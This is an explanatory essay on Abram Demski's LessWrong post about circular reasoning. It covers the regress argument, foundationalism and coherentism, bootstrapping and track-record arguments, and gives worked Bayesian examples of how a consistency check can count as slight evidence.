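# Abram Demski's "Circular Reasoning" and how agents can justify their own reasoning

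## What does "Circular Reasoning" claim?

Circular reasoning is reasoning in which the conclusion, or something that depends on it, also serves as a premise. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, and people who find a circle in an opponent's argument often consider the argument refuted. Circles are harder to dismiss in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, because anyone who tries to give a reason for every belief, and for every reason, soon has few options left. One of them is to use an earlier belief as a reason.

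On 5 August 2024 Abram Demski, a researcher who works on AI alignment and the theory of rational agents, published *Circular Reasoning* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He argues that circular arguments are logically valid, though they should not usually convince anyone, and that a valid one is slight evidence for its conclusion. He also argues that some circularity in justification seems unavoidable in practice, so critics of a circular argument should challenge its premises and steps rather than its circularity. The post is almost entirely about epistemology and overlaps heavily with an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. A single footnote connects the subject to tiling, the study of when an agent has no motive to change how it makes decisions.

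### Validity

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are in fact false. For example, "all fish can sing, a trout is a fish, so a trout can sing" is a valid argument. The smallest possible circle, from A to A, is also valid, because its premise can't be true while its conclusion is false. A longer circle, say from A to B and back to A, can contain a faulty step, because A may not imply B. (Strictly, A still follows from A, and only the derivation fails.) But that step would be just as faulty in a non-circular argument. Demski concludes that anyone who objects to circularity as such needs some standard other than validity.

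Put this way, the claim is modest. One commenter remarked that people who call circular arguments "invalid" tend to mean that they are unconvincing or useless, and Demski agrees that they are usually unconvincing. If circular arguments are bad, the reason is related to the purpose of arguments rather than their validity.

The running example in *Circular Reasoning* is a dialogue that also appears in Yudkowsky's essay. Alice asks Bob why he believes in God, and he cites the authority of the Bible. She asks why he believes the Bible, and he answers that it was inspired by God, whom we can trust because he is all-knowing and good. Demski defends both steps. If the Bible tells the truth and says that God exists, God exists. If an all-knowing and benevolent God inspired the Bible, it is reasonable to conclude that the Bible tells the truth.

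Bob's circular argument has a small gap. He uses the Bible to conclude that God exists, but to conclude that the Bible is true, he needs the stronger premise that a good and all-knowing God exists and inspired it. He can close the gap by adding that the Bible asserts all of this too. The example illustrates Demski's advice because we find the gap by checking the individual steps, not by noticing that the argument is circular.

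A commenter thought that Demski had picked the wrong formula for circular reasoning. "A implies A" is a law of logic that holds whether or not A is true, so accepting it commits nobody to believing A, and the commenter did not consider it circular. The commenter proposed "(A implies A) implies A" instead, which concludes that A is true from the fact that A implies itself. This formula is not a law of logic, because when A is false, its premise is still true but its conclusion is false. Demski replied that he had meant an inference from A as a premise to A as a conclusion, which logicians write A ⊢ A. He thought the commenter's formula was an uncharitable reading of most arguments that people call circular, and that it did not fit the image of a path leading back to its start. The commenter answered that A ⊢ A only draws out what the reasoner has already affirmed, and that if this makes an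 argument circular, then perhaps every valid deduction is circular.

The two agree that A follows from A and does not follow from "A implies A". They disagree about which of these inferences should be called circular reasoning. Their exchange also shows the limits of the claim that circular reasoning is valid. Bob has two conditionals: if the Bible is true, God exists, and if God exists, the Bible is true. If he already accepts that the Bible is true or that God exists, he can infer the other. If he accepts only the conditionals, he can infer neither, since both also hold when the Bible is false and there is no God. Mathematicians often use this structure. To show that six conditions are equivalent, they prove that the first implies the second, the second the third, and so on back to the first. This proves that the six are either all true or all false, but not whether they are true in a given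 case. So Demski is right about arguments that take A as a premise, but his point does not support someone who claims to have derived A from the loop alone. Many complaints about circularity are probably about that second kind of argument.

Another reader worried that Demski was treating circularity as a source of validity, and pointed out that adding a loop to a series of bad inferences does not fix them. Demski agreed that this would be a bad misunderstanding, was "a bit incredulous" that anyone would read him that way, and said he would try to edit the text. The earlier version, quoted in a comment, referred to critiquing "circular arguments" by a standard other than validity. The present text of *Circular Reasoning* refers instead to critiquing "circularity itself", and adds a sentence conceding that a longer circle may contain an invalid step. The revised claim is that circularity makes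 an argument neither valid nor invalid, which is narrower than the section title, "Circular Reasoning is Valid", suggests.

### Persuasion, history and reasons

Demski argues that a circular argument is flawed mainly because it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the conclusion. He suspects that people make such arguments so often because they reach for what should be convincing from their own point of view. But failing to persuade is a defect only in an attempt to persuade. If Alice is curious about how Bob thinks and Bob is honestly explaining it, he makes no error by describing a loop. If she objects to the loop, she is only reminding him that he hasn't given her a convincing argument. Demski accuses her of treating arguments as soldiers, a LessWrong phrase for valuing an argument by the side it supports. In a footnote, he says he isn't accusing mathematicians of the same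 mistake when they keep circles out of their proofs, since a proof is meant to convince someone of something they don't yet accept.

Demski traces the wish to ban circular reasoning to a wish for an objective, third-person way to judge disagreements. He thinks this causes trouble because "justification" then has to mean both whatever would persuade an opponent and whatever makes a belief reasonable for the person who holds it. He denies that one concept can consistently do both.

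When Alice asks Bob "why do you believe that?", she may want to know how he came to hold the belief or what he now thinks makes it reasonable. Demski imagines a reader who takes the question in the first sense and objects that Bob's story cannot be true. If Bob came to believe in God by reading the Bible, then he did not first come to trust the Bible because God wrote it. Whether one belief came first or the two arrived together, they did not each cause the other. Demski grants this, and even grants that Bob has made a mistake in practice, but he answers that Bob may be explaining what he now thinks makes his belief reasonable rather than how he came to hold it.

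Demski illustrates the difference between a belief's cause and its justification with a philosophy student he once heard explain why he had adopted presentism, the view that only the present exists. The student said it had felt similar to other things he believed, and his adviser told him that this was not a very good reason. Demski then imagines the adviser supplying better reasons, which the student comes to endorse. The feeling of similarity would still be the cause of the belief, but the justification would have changed. Because the reasons a person would give today are not ordered in time as causes are, the fact that causes cannot run in a circle does not show that reasons cannot.

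Demski's imagined reader replies that, whatever one says about history, justifications must not run in a circle either. Demski calls this the central mistake he wrote the post to oppose. He says the requirement looks reasonable for any one belief but causes a global problem, the regress argument.

### The regress argument and the replies to it

As *Circular Reasoning* presents it, the argument goes:

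1. Every belief requires justification.
2. Any justification must itself rest on other beliefs.
3. So any chain of justification leads to an infinite regress, meaning either a circle or an infinite chain that never repeats.
4. An infinite regress does not count as a working justification.
5. So no proper justification is possible for anything.

The premises are hard to give up. A belief that needs no justification looks like a dogma. If something other than a belief can justify a belief, someone has to explain how. A regress seems only to postpone the point at which a reason has to justify something. Yet the conclusion is also very hard to accept, since it applies to every belief, including belief in the regress argument. Demski argues that we have to accept at least one of five unwelcome options.

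| What one accepts | Effect on the argument | School |
|---|---|---|
| Some beliefs do not require justification | Step 1 is false | Foundationalism |
| Some justifications do not rest on beliefs | Step 2 is false | Foundationalism |
| Some chains of justification may be circular | Step 4 is false of some circles | Coherentism |
| Some chains may be infinite and never repeat | Step 4 is false of some endless chains | Infinitism |
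| No beliefs are permissible | The conclusion stands | Scepticism, in the traditional term |

There is no sixth option because the reasons behind any belief must either stop, return to an earlier point, or go on forever. If they stop, they stop at a belief that needs no support or at one supported by something other than a belief. Someone who rejects all four of these outcomes has to stop believing things.

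Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from further beliefs, and that all other beliefs rest on them. Demski's description allows several versions. The foundations may need no justification, they may be the only beliefs that can justify themselves, or something other than a belief may justify them. His example of the last version is perception, where perhaps the perceiving itself justifies a belief about what one directly perceives. Mathematics also has foundations, namely axioms, which nobody has to justify, and rules of inference for deriving things from them. Demski thinks this works because mathematics can stay hypothetical. People check whether a theorem's axioms hold, or hold closely enough, when they apply it to a particular case. But he wants all beliefs about what is actually true to stay open to re-examination, even though nobody can re-examine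 everything at once.

Coherentism accepts some circles, because it allows beliefs to support one another. Infinitism accepts endless chains of justification, and Demski says it seems rare. A commenter thought it less unusual for Bayesians, who treat learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each revision starts from the probabilities the previous one produced, so if revision is continuous, infinitely many updates occur within the first minute. Demski disagreed, arguing that a finite amount of evidence gives a finite chain, whether it is counted as one step or several. Someone watching a temperature change in real time can revise once, using the whole record of the change. Counting every update in between wouldn't produce a chain, because there is a third moment between any two, so no update directly follows another.

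Foundherentism combines foundationalism and coherentism. On this view, some beliefs are more basic than others, but any belief can still be supported or criticised using the rest. Demski favours this position and says it seems to be the most popular, though he cites no survey.

### From chains to whole systems

*Circular Reasoning* begins with one meaning of "coherentism" and ends with another. The first is a view about chains of reasons, on which a belief can draw support from a chain that eventually leads back to it. The inference from A to A, Bob's loop, and the option of letting some chains be circular all concern this view. The second is a view about whole systems of belief, on which we assess how well all the beliefs fit together, and a single belief is justified by its place in the system. Demski has moved to this second view by his conclusion, where justification has become "a coherence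 condition" on a set of beliefs. He adds in a footnote that this suits the probabilist outlook, since the basic arguments for Bayesian reasoning are coherence theorems, which are results about which sets of probabilities and preferences are consistent.

Demski does not remark on the change, but it affects what he has to defend. Someone who assesses whole systems of beliefs need not say that any belief gains support from a circular argument. They can instead reject the regress argument's earlier assumption that justification comes in chains. That position seems safer, because it does not require Bob's belief in God to make itself more credible, but it also establishes less. Under the rules of probability, Bob cannot put the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 70% as well, but he can choose 70% and 30%, or 10% and 90%. He can also have a system made up entirely of unrelated beliefs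 that do not support one another. A coherentist about justification normally wants more than that from a system, and Demski does not specify how much more.

When Demski met the regress argument as an undergraduate, he identified strongly as a foundationalist, and he expects that many LessWrong readers will be drawn to the same view. He now thinks that even excellent foundations, such as classical logic, set theory or Bayesianism, need the same kind of justification as everything else. He says that no set of axioms will seem obvious to every human being once stated, and that it takes work to make them seem so, though he offers this more as an observation about practice than as a proof. He also suspects that the regress argument looks like a paradox only because it oversimplifies justification, which may work differently in different contexts.

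Demski treats coherence as a condition of rationality. It rules out some belief systems but does not select among the rest, just as a circular argument cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its claims. He says that all coherent positions are equally justified "from their own perspectives", but denies that they are equally true or equally good. Alice may well find Bob's beliefs coherent, and if she still thinks he is wrong, she will have to dispute what he says about the Bible.

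## Can a circular argument be evidence for its conclusion?

Demski claims that a valid circular argument is slight evidence for its conclusion because the argument could have failed. In *Circular Reasoning* he imagines a different Bible, whose author claims to be an all-knowing God who is evil and deceptive. Bob still believes in God because the Bible tells him to. But when Alice asks why he believes the Bible, he has no answer, since he would be trusting a self-declared liar. Anyone who follows Bob's reasoning will find this problem, and should then think less of his position.

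Demski combines this with a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, your credence before a test (your degree of belief, expressed as a probability) must equal the average of the credences you might have after it, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one possible result would lower your credence, another must raise it. Since finding a contradiction in Bob's beliefs would count against them, finding none must count in their favour.

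Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has a credence of 0.20 in Bob's whole view that a good and all-knowing God exists and inspired a truthful Bible. If the view is true, it contains no contradiction for her to find. If it is false, she thinks she still has a 0.9 chance of finding none, because many false views are consistent.

| Result of tracing Bob's argument | Chance of the result | Alice's credence afterwards |
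|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.92 | 0.20 / 0.92 ≈ 0.217 |
| A contradiction | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 |

The weighted average of 0.217 and 0 is 0.20, as the rule requires, so Bob's argument has raised Alice's credence by less than two percentage points. In a footnote, Demski also counts "probabilistic contradictions" as failures. For example, if Alice found a claim in the Bible that God is deceptive, her credence would fall, but not to zero, because a deceptive God could write a truthful Bible, though this is improbable.

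One commenter accepted that there might be an extremely small update, but thought it would concern the consistency of Bob's assumptions rather than his conclusion. That seems too strict, because Bob's view includes his conclusion. The conclusion gains less credence than the view as a whole, though. Suppose Alice's credence that God exists is 0.50, with 0.20 from Bob's view and 0.30 from other views on which God exists. If those other views have no bearing on whether she finds a contradiction in Bob's, finding none raises that credence only from 0.50 to about 0.511.

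Demski says in another footnote that the argument does not have to be circular. Finding no contradiction along any path through Bob's beliefs would also be evidence for them, provided Alice thought beforehand that she might find one. His claim about circular arguments is therefore part of a more general claim about checking beliefs for consistency. One reader described the method as spot-checking many parts of a world model. If Bob's view passed ten independent checks like Alice's, her credence in it would rise from 0.20 to about 0.42. But some false views are entirely consistent and would pass every check. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob's view, if false, is one of these, her credence cannot rise above one third, however many checks it passes.

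### Circles that could not have failed

Another commenter objected that people can build a simple circular argument for any conclusion. The commenter reasoned that since these arguments all have the same form, they must all give their conclusions the same support, and that support must be zero.

This is correct when the argument's only premise is its conclusion. If Bob argues that God exists because God exists, Alice will find no contradiction in the step whether he is right or wrong. The likelihood of finding none is therefore 1 in both cases, and her credence stays at 0.20. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) use the same example in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, where they distinguish how convinced an argument leaves us from how much it changes our minds. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, and a believer who hears it will still be convinced afterwards. But it changes nobody's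 mind, which in their view makes it as poor as an argument can be.

The objection depends on the false assumption that arguments with the same form must be equally strong. Almost two decades before Demski's post, Hahn, Oaksford and Corner extended a probabilistic account of fallacies to circular arguments in *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength* (2005). Hahn and Oaksford argue more generally in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007) that begging the question and other textbook fallacies can be strong or weak depending on their content. For example, physicists use electrons to explain the tracks in a cloud chamber and cite the tracks as evidence for electrons. Their argument is good because they have observed the tracks and other explanations of them are worse.

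A third commenter noticed that we can make any claim circular by splitting it in two. Instead of saying that an object exists, we can say that its left half exists if its right half does, and vice versa. If we assume that the halves exist together, the check cannot fail and the split adds no evidence. If we had described the halves separately and then discovered that neither could exist without the other, we would have learned something, but we could have learned it without a circular argument.

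The post *When circular reasoning is logical evidence* proposes the related test of looking for a "parody argument", an equally good circular argument for a rival conclusion. It describes an imaginary universe in which time repeats every two hours, and tiny blue creatures that live for an hour and a half and duplicate themselves every hour. If the creatures fill space now, they will fill it in two hours, which is the same moment as now, and this supposedly explains why they fill it. But if there are no creatures now, there will be none in two hours, which explains their absence equally well, so the two arguments cancel out.

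The post's second example is a species of beetle that lives packed together in a honeycomb. Cubic beetles fit together without gaps, which protects them from cold and predators, so cubes become more common, and this makes it even more useful to be a cube. The same argument works for tetrahedral beetles. (Regular tetrahedra actually leave gaps, but some irregular ones don't.) It fails for spherical beetles, which can't fill the space between them. The circular argument gives some reason to expect beetles of a shape that packs tightly rather than spheres, but no reason to expect cubes in particular.

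### Does going back to the start add anything?

A commenter also objected that every sound circular argument is a tautology, true whatever the facts are, and so cannot justify changing what we expect. Demski asked whether mathematical proofs should then never change anyone's beliefs either. He thought the commenter was assuming logical omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of what one believes. A logically omniscient Alice would already know whether Bob's view contained a contradiction, but the real Alice has to trace his argument to check.

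This reply seems right about human reasoners, but standard probability theory describes a logically omniscient reasoner. Demski extends conservation of expected evidence to the discovery of a contradiction. The extension is natural, but the usual proofs of the rule don't cover it.

Demski also denied that sound circular arguments have to be tautologies. In an argument from A to B and back to A, the claims "if A then B", "if B then A" and A itself may all be facts about the world that could have been otherwise.

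The commenter then restated the objection in terms of repetition. If we delete every step that repeats something already given, we can still reach the same conclusions, so whatever we can learn from a circular argument we can also learn from arguments without repetition. Demski replied with a point from another commenter, AnthonyC, that a valid circle shows its claims to be a "package deal", meaning that anyone who accepts one of them has to accept the rest. The first commenter answered that several non-repeating arguments could show this too.

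The equivalence theorems mentioned earlier help to settle the matter. Showing directly that each of six conditions implies each of the others takes thirty implications, but arranging the implications in a circle takes only six. A mathematician could write these as six separate results, none repeating another, and together they would still lead from the first condition back to itself. The commenter is right that returning to A gives no further support to someone who started from A, but the implication that closes the circle matters to someone who accepts the sixth condition and doubts the first.

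AnthonyC added that people can use a valid circle to find an inconsistency in their beliefs, but not to decide whether to accept or reject the whole package. Learning that a circle is valid can even lower one's credence in its conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, treats the two as independent, and then learns that each implies the other. Either both are true, which had a probability of 0.18, or both are false, which had a probability of 0.28. Their credence in each is now 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39, which is higher than before for B but lower for A. Learning that A and B are equivalent is different from surviving a check for contradictions, which is the source of Demski's slight positive evidence.

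### Bootstrapping

Philosophers have a similar debate about whether someone can use a source of information to show that the same source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel introduced the best-known example in 2000. In it, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, though it does. She sees that it reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge matched the tank this time. After doing this for many days, she concludes from her unbroken record of matches that the gauge is reliable.

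Vogel calls this bootstrapping and considers it illegitimate. He used it to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge and Roxanne's eyesight are both reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she is justified at every step. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

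Coherentists face this problem too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports an argument by James Van Cleve that they change only the timing of the knowledge. On their view, Roxanne comes to know the individual fuel levels and the gauge's reliability at the same time, once her beliefs fit together well enough. But she has still gone through the same steps and learned about the gauge too easily.

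The philosopher Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, traces at least part of the trouble to what he calls a no-lose investigation. An investigation of some claim is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

1. The claim is not justified for the investigator at the start.
2. The investigator knows in advance that the claim's negation will not be justified for them at the end.
3. The investigator knows in advance that if the claim is true, it will be justified for them at the end.

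Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester obeys, and all his stories happen to be true. But it would be absurd for the king to end the evening with a justified belief in the rumour, because he knew beforehand that he would hear nothing against it.

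The same reasoning applies to credences. If no result of a test could lower your credence, no result can raise it, because your expected credence after the test must equal your credence before it. Roxanne will record a match every day whether or not the gauge works, because she checks the tank only by reading the gauge, so her record should not change her credence. If she measured the fuel with a dipstick, she could find a mismatch, and repeated matches would then be evidence. Bob's argument could also have failed, but only from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know what his Bible contains. If Alice already knows that it names a good God as its author, and has already seen how the two beliefs fit together, she gains nothing from hearing the argument.

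Vogel himself doubted that an investigation is defective merely because it can have only one result. The process by which I know that I'm conscious can never lead me to conclude that I'm not, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum answers that this case doesn't meet his first condition, since anyone able to investigate the question already has justification for believing that they are conscious. He gives more weight to Van Cleve's argument that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. He might accept some bootstrapping to avoid scepticism, but he is much less willing to accept no-lose investigations.

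### When someone offers only a circle

A commenter argued that a circular argument should normally count slightly against its conclusion. People who want to convince us usually give the best argument they have, so a circular argument suggests that they don't have a better one, and true conclusions are more likely than false ones to have better arguments available.

This does not contradict Demski, because Bob's choice of argument is separate evidence from the argument's consistency. Suppose the chance that Bob would offer only a circular argument is 0.3 if his view is true and 0.5 if it is false, and that in either case his choice is independent of whether Alice finds a contradiction. The probability that his view is true, he offers only a circular argument, and Alice finds no contradiction is 0.20 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.06. The corresponding probability with his view false is 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.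 Alice's credence therefore falls from 0.20 to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.143. Without the consistency check it would have fallen to about 0.130. So the check helps Bob, as Demski says, but hearing his argument can still leave Alice less convinced than before, as the commenter says.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that weak arguments can backfire in this way. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. Two contestants, one who wanted the judge to answer "longer" and one who wanted "shorter", could see all the sticks, and each could reveal one. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", but if the contestant who wants that answer reveals it, it also suggests that they had nothing longer to show.

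The researchers also asked participants which stick they expected a contestant to reveal first. The 485 who expected the strongest available evidence judged against a contestant who showed a weak stick, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the 238 who did not expect this, the average was 50.1. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) similarly argue in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* that faint praise lowers our opinion of someone because we notice what the speaker has left out.

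The selection objection therefore depends on why Bob gave a circular argument. If he is trying to convert Alice, or if she has asked for all his reasons and he answers honestly, she can infer that he probably has nothing better. If she has only asked how his belief in God fits with his trust in the Bible, he would give the circular argument whatever other reasons he had, so his answer should not count against him. The commenter also thought the effect should usually be small, since most people argue badly even when they are right.

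### Counting the same evidence twice

Demski does warn against one kind of circular reasoning, in which evidence passes round a loop and seems stronger each time it returns. He explains it with an analogy from *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People in a line can count themselves by passing along a piece of paper, with each person adding one to the number on it. If they are in a ring and nobody stops the paper, it returns to people who have already counted themselves, and the total keeps growing.

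Pearl used the analogy to explain belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities in a network of connected claims. Each claim sends its neighbours messages about how strongly the evidence supports it. A message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour contributed, so that its own support isn't sent back to it. This is enough when the network has no loops, but in a loop, support can travel all the way round and be counted again as new evidence.

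Suppose Bob starts with even odds on whether the Bible is true and then finds evidence that favours its truth by 3 to 1. His credence should rise to 0.75, and he reasonably becomes more confident in God as a result. But if he then treats this new confidence in God as further evidence for the Bible, he multiplies his odds by three again and reaches 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. Doing this once more takes him to 27 to 1, or about 0.96, even though he has learned nothing since the first step.

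Demski describes re-examining a belief as blotting it out and estimating it again from one's other beliefs. To do this properly, Bob would have to remove his belief in the Bible together with whatever confidence in God he had drawn from it. Alice also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. She moved from 0.20 to 0.217 because Bob's argument might have contained a contradiction and did not. If she traces the argument again, she already knows the result, so her credence should stay at 0.217.

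## Can justification avoid circles, and which circles are acceptable?

In *Circular Reasoning*, Demski rejects foundationalism, the natural way out of the regress argument for anyone who thinks justification should never be circular. He does so because he thinks foundations such as Bayesianism and set theory need the same kind of justification as everything else. He concludes that circles or endless chains are "mathematically inevitable", and that circles seem inevitable in practice.

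Mangum (2025), in *The Nature of Reasoning in Theology, Philosophy, and Mathematics*, represents a person's beliefs as points, with arrows from each belief to the beliefs that support it. If there are finitely many points, following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a belief with no outgoing arrow or back to one already visited. So a finite set of beliefs contains a foundation or a circle. To conclude that there is a circle, Demski needs the further premise that no belief can be a foundation.

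### Do foundations need support?

A commenter objected that the post never argues for the practical claim. Demski agreed that it "doesn't really contain a significant argument for this point" and called the claim more of an observation. He said the closest he came to an argument was remarking that foundations need justifying too and that no axioms will seem obvious to everyone.

Another commenter valued the post as a short statement of coherentism but thought it dismissed foundationalism far too quickly. Foundationalists look for beliefs, or things like perceptual appearances, that can justify other beliefs and intuitively aren't the sort of thing that needs justification, rather than picking arbitrary beliefs and excusing them from questioning. Demski may find their arguments for particular foundations unpersuasive, but the commenter thought he should have engaged with them. The commenter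 also thought he had misunderstood what foundationalists say about obviousness. A principle that isn't obvious at first may still need no further justification once you fully understand it.

The commenter quoted Howard Nye's *Directly Plausible Principles* (2015), a chapter on method in ethics. Nye calls a principle directly plausible if it seems true when considered apart from what it implies and what implies it. He treats this plausibility as foundational but not infallible, because confusion about what a principle says can make it seem plausible. He imagines a slaveholder who thinks that race matters morally in itself. The slaveholder may find this implausible once someone points out that race amounts to superficial traits, such as skin colour and hair texture, that result from where a person's ancestors lived.

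Demski says it takes work to make axioms seem obvious, but the reply shows that this is ambiguous. The work could be explaining what an axiom means, which doesn't have to add anything to the chain of reasons, or giving reasons for the axiom, which does. (The line isn't always sharp, since the slaveholder is also reminded of a fact about race.) Demski's own examples mostly seem to need reasons. Bayesians defend their rules with coherence theorems, and mathematicians have defended the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, partly by pointing to the theorems that depend on it. The axiom of choice therefore gets some of its support from theorems it is used to prove.

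Demski has a good case against ending justification at grand theories, but he hasn't ruled out a more modest foundation, such as the experience of seeming to see something red. Our wish to keep all our beliefs open to re-examination doesn't help his case, because we can re-examine one of Nye's principles and give it up even if it never depended on other beliefs for support.

The commenter who had asked for an argument rejected all five of Demski's options and held that justification ends in the expected value of reasoning. This is how well things would go on average if we trusted a given assumption, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. According to the commenter, we are justified in trusting the assumption if that calculation is accurate. The commenter added that the value of reasoning comes from "the territory, not the map", meaning from the world rather than our beliefs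 about it.

Demski answered that the commenter's view sounds like one of his options, that some justifications don't rest on beliefs. He seems to be right. The commenter went on to say that chains of justification end in observations, which enter the calculation as beliefs. Those beliefs are foundations if they need no support, and if the world supports them directly, their justification doesn't rest on other beliefs, as Demski said. And anyone who wants a reason to think their calculations are accurate will probably have to look at how well they have worked so far, then reason about the results using the same methods.

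### Reflective loops

Yudkowsky discusses this predicament in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He believes that the Sun will rise tomorrow because he has seen it rise on thousands of days. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, and he asks what justifies that assumption. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the evidence equally well. But if he trusts the razor because it has worked before, he is making the same assumption again.

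The rules of probability don't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If we began by thinking that each ball had the same fixed chance of being red, and that this chance was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we began by thinking that the urn held ten red and ten white balls, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. What we conclude from the same evidence depends on what we believed at the start. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think an event less likely the more often it has happened. They would defend a method that has never worked by citing its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

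His own approach is to treat "Should I trust Occam's razor?" and "Should I trust my brain?" like other deep questions. He asks how well the razor has worked, what arguments from probability theory support it, and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. He has reason to doubt his brain, because natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna rather than for mathematics. He also has reason to trust it, because selection would have quickly eliminated brains that learned backwards from experience.

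He has to do all this with the brain he is examining. If he trusted a computer instead, that would still be his own decision. He also doesn't think he could start from nothing, because you can't explain any argument to a rock. A person must already be able to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B" before an argument is much use to them.

Yudkowsky denies that this licenses circular logic. His example of a bad circle is a sheet of paper that reads, in effect, "Everything on this sheet is true, and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." If believing the sheet were a way to learn the mass of helium, people could discover facts about the universe without observing it. Nothing connects the text to helium, so it would be right only by a miraculous coincidence. By contrast, he can plausibly explain how evolution and experience produced brains that get some things right.

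Yudkowsky treats the Bible the same way. If it had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry and had been right about everything else we could check, he would take its claim to come from God seriously, though he would also consider other explanations, such as aliens. As it is, any reason to doubt the Bible is also a reason to doubt its assurance that it is trustworthy. He thinks common sense should be enough to tell reflective loops from circular logic, but he admits that people attached to a bad circle will call it a reflective loop.

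Demski objects that Yudkowsky mostly fails to show a structural difference between acceptable and unacceptable circles, and criticises what religious people believe instead. He also finds two pieces of advice in Yudkowsky's essay that are in tension. The first is to use everything you know to re-evaluate your assumptions. On this advice, circles need no special treatment, and some will form because we use all our information. The second, which Demski infers from Yudkowsky's examples, is that acceptable loops have to pass through beliefs about how we reach our beliefs. This means we have to judge a step of reasoning as an example of a general kind of reasoning, and can't call it reliable just because its conclusion is true. Demski considers this a form of foundationalism because it gives beliefs about method a special role.

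The two pieces of advice may be compatible. Using everything we know includes using what we know about how beliefs come to match the world, and that knowledge counts against the sheet of paper. Beliefs about method would then matter because they bear on so many questions, and they would need no special protection. But this supports Demski's first objection, since we would be rejecting the paper because of facts about paper and helium rather than because the argument is circular.

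Demski suggested in another discussion that using our best principles of reasoning to assess those same principles, as Yudkowsky recommends, is structurally different from assuming them as axioms. Yudkowsky had not emphasised this difference. If I conclude from induction's past successes that it will keep working, I am using induction, whereas if I argue that induction works because induction works, I have made my conclusion a premise.

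### Track-record arguments

Two decades before Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher William Alston drew a similar distinction in his paper *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. It is epistemically circular if its conclusion is that a source of belief, such as perception, is reliable, and we have to rely on that source to get the premises.

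Alston's main example is a track-record argument for perception. Someone looks out of the window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, and there is one. We collect many cases like this, find that, say, 97% of the beliefs are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. The argument doesn't assume as a premise that perception is reliable, but somebody has to look to find out whether the goldfinch was there, even if only at a photograph. Alston finds the same circularity in less direct arguments, such as that perception is reliable because it helps us predict and control events, or because different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. We have to look to see whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out whether other people agree.

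Alston still thinks that a track-record argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose I am justified in believing that there is a tree in front of me if it looks that way and I have no good reason to think otherwise. Then I rely on perception being reliable in practice, but I don't first need to be justified in believing that it is. Beliefs like the one about the tree can therefore serve as premises and give the conclusion that perception is reliable a justification it lacked before.

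Alston also argues that it would be arbitrary to demand more. If an experience can justify my belief only when I already have a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then by the same reasoning I need a further belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point, meeting a condition has to be enough to justify a belief, and he sees no reason why this can't happen at the first step.

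He accepts that the argument won't convince someone who doesn't trust perception even in practice, since they will reject the premises. It can help someone who still trusts their eyes but wonders whether they have good reason to. The argument also can't give us what he calls fully reflective justification, which requires showing that every belief we use along the way is justified. If we tried this with perception, we would soon have to use its reliability as an explicit premise, and the argument would become logically circular. He thinks coherentists face the same problem, because they would have to show that coherent beliefs tend to be true. We can show that any particular belief is justified, but we can't show this for all our beliefs at once.

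Alston's argument supports Demski less than it might seem to. He says the circle is harmless because experience can justify perceptual beliefs before we have any justified belief about perception in general. This again assumes that some justifications don't rest on beliefs, a view Demski classes as foundationalist.

An unreliable source could pass the same test. A fortune-teller could form beliefs by gazing into a crystal ball, check them by gazing into it again, and conclude that the ball is reliable. Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, say that Alston partly recognises this problem but still thinks the argument works for sources that are in fact reliable. He can say this because he is an externalist, who thinks a belief can be justified by facts the believer isn't aware of. Bondy and Delaplante reply that if we can't tell the good track-record arguments from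 the bad ones, none of them gives us a reason to believe its conclusion. They compare this to smelling milk when you have a cold. Not smelling anything sour is no reason to think the milk is good, because you wouldn't smell anything if it were bad either.

Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the premises of an epistemically circular argument are easy to justify, people can use such arguments to support crystal balls, or can justify their trust in a source far too easily. If we require evidence for the premises, the argument becomes logically circular.

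The crystal ball example also shows that the distinction between using a principle and assuming it doesn't tell us which circles are acceptable. The fortune-teller uses the ball without assuming as a premise that it is reliable, just as Yudkowsky uses induction.

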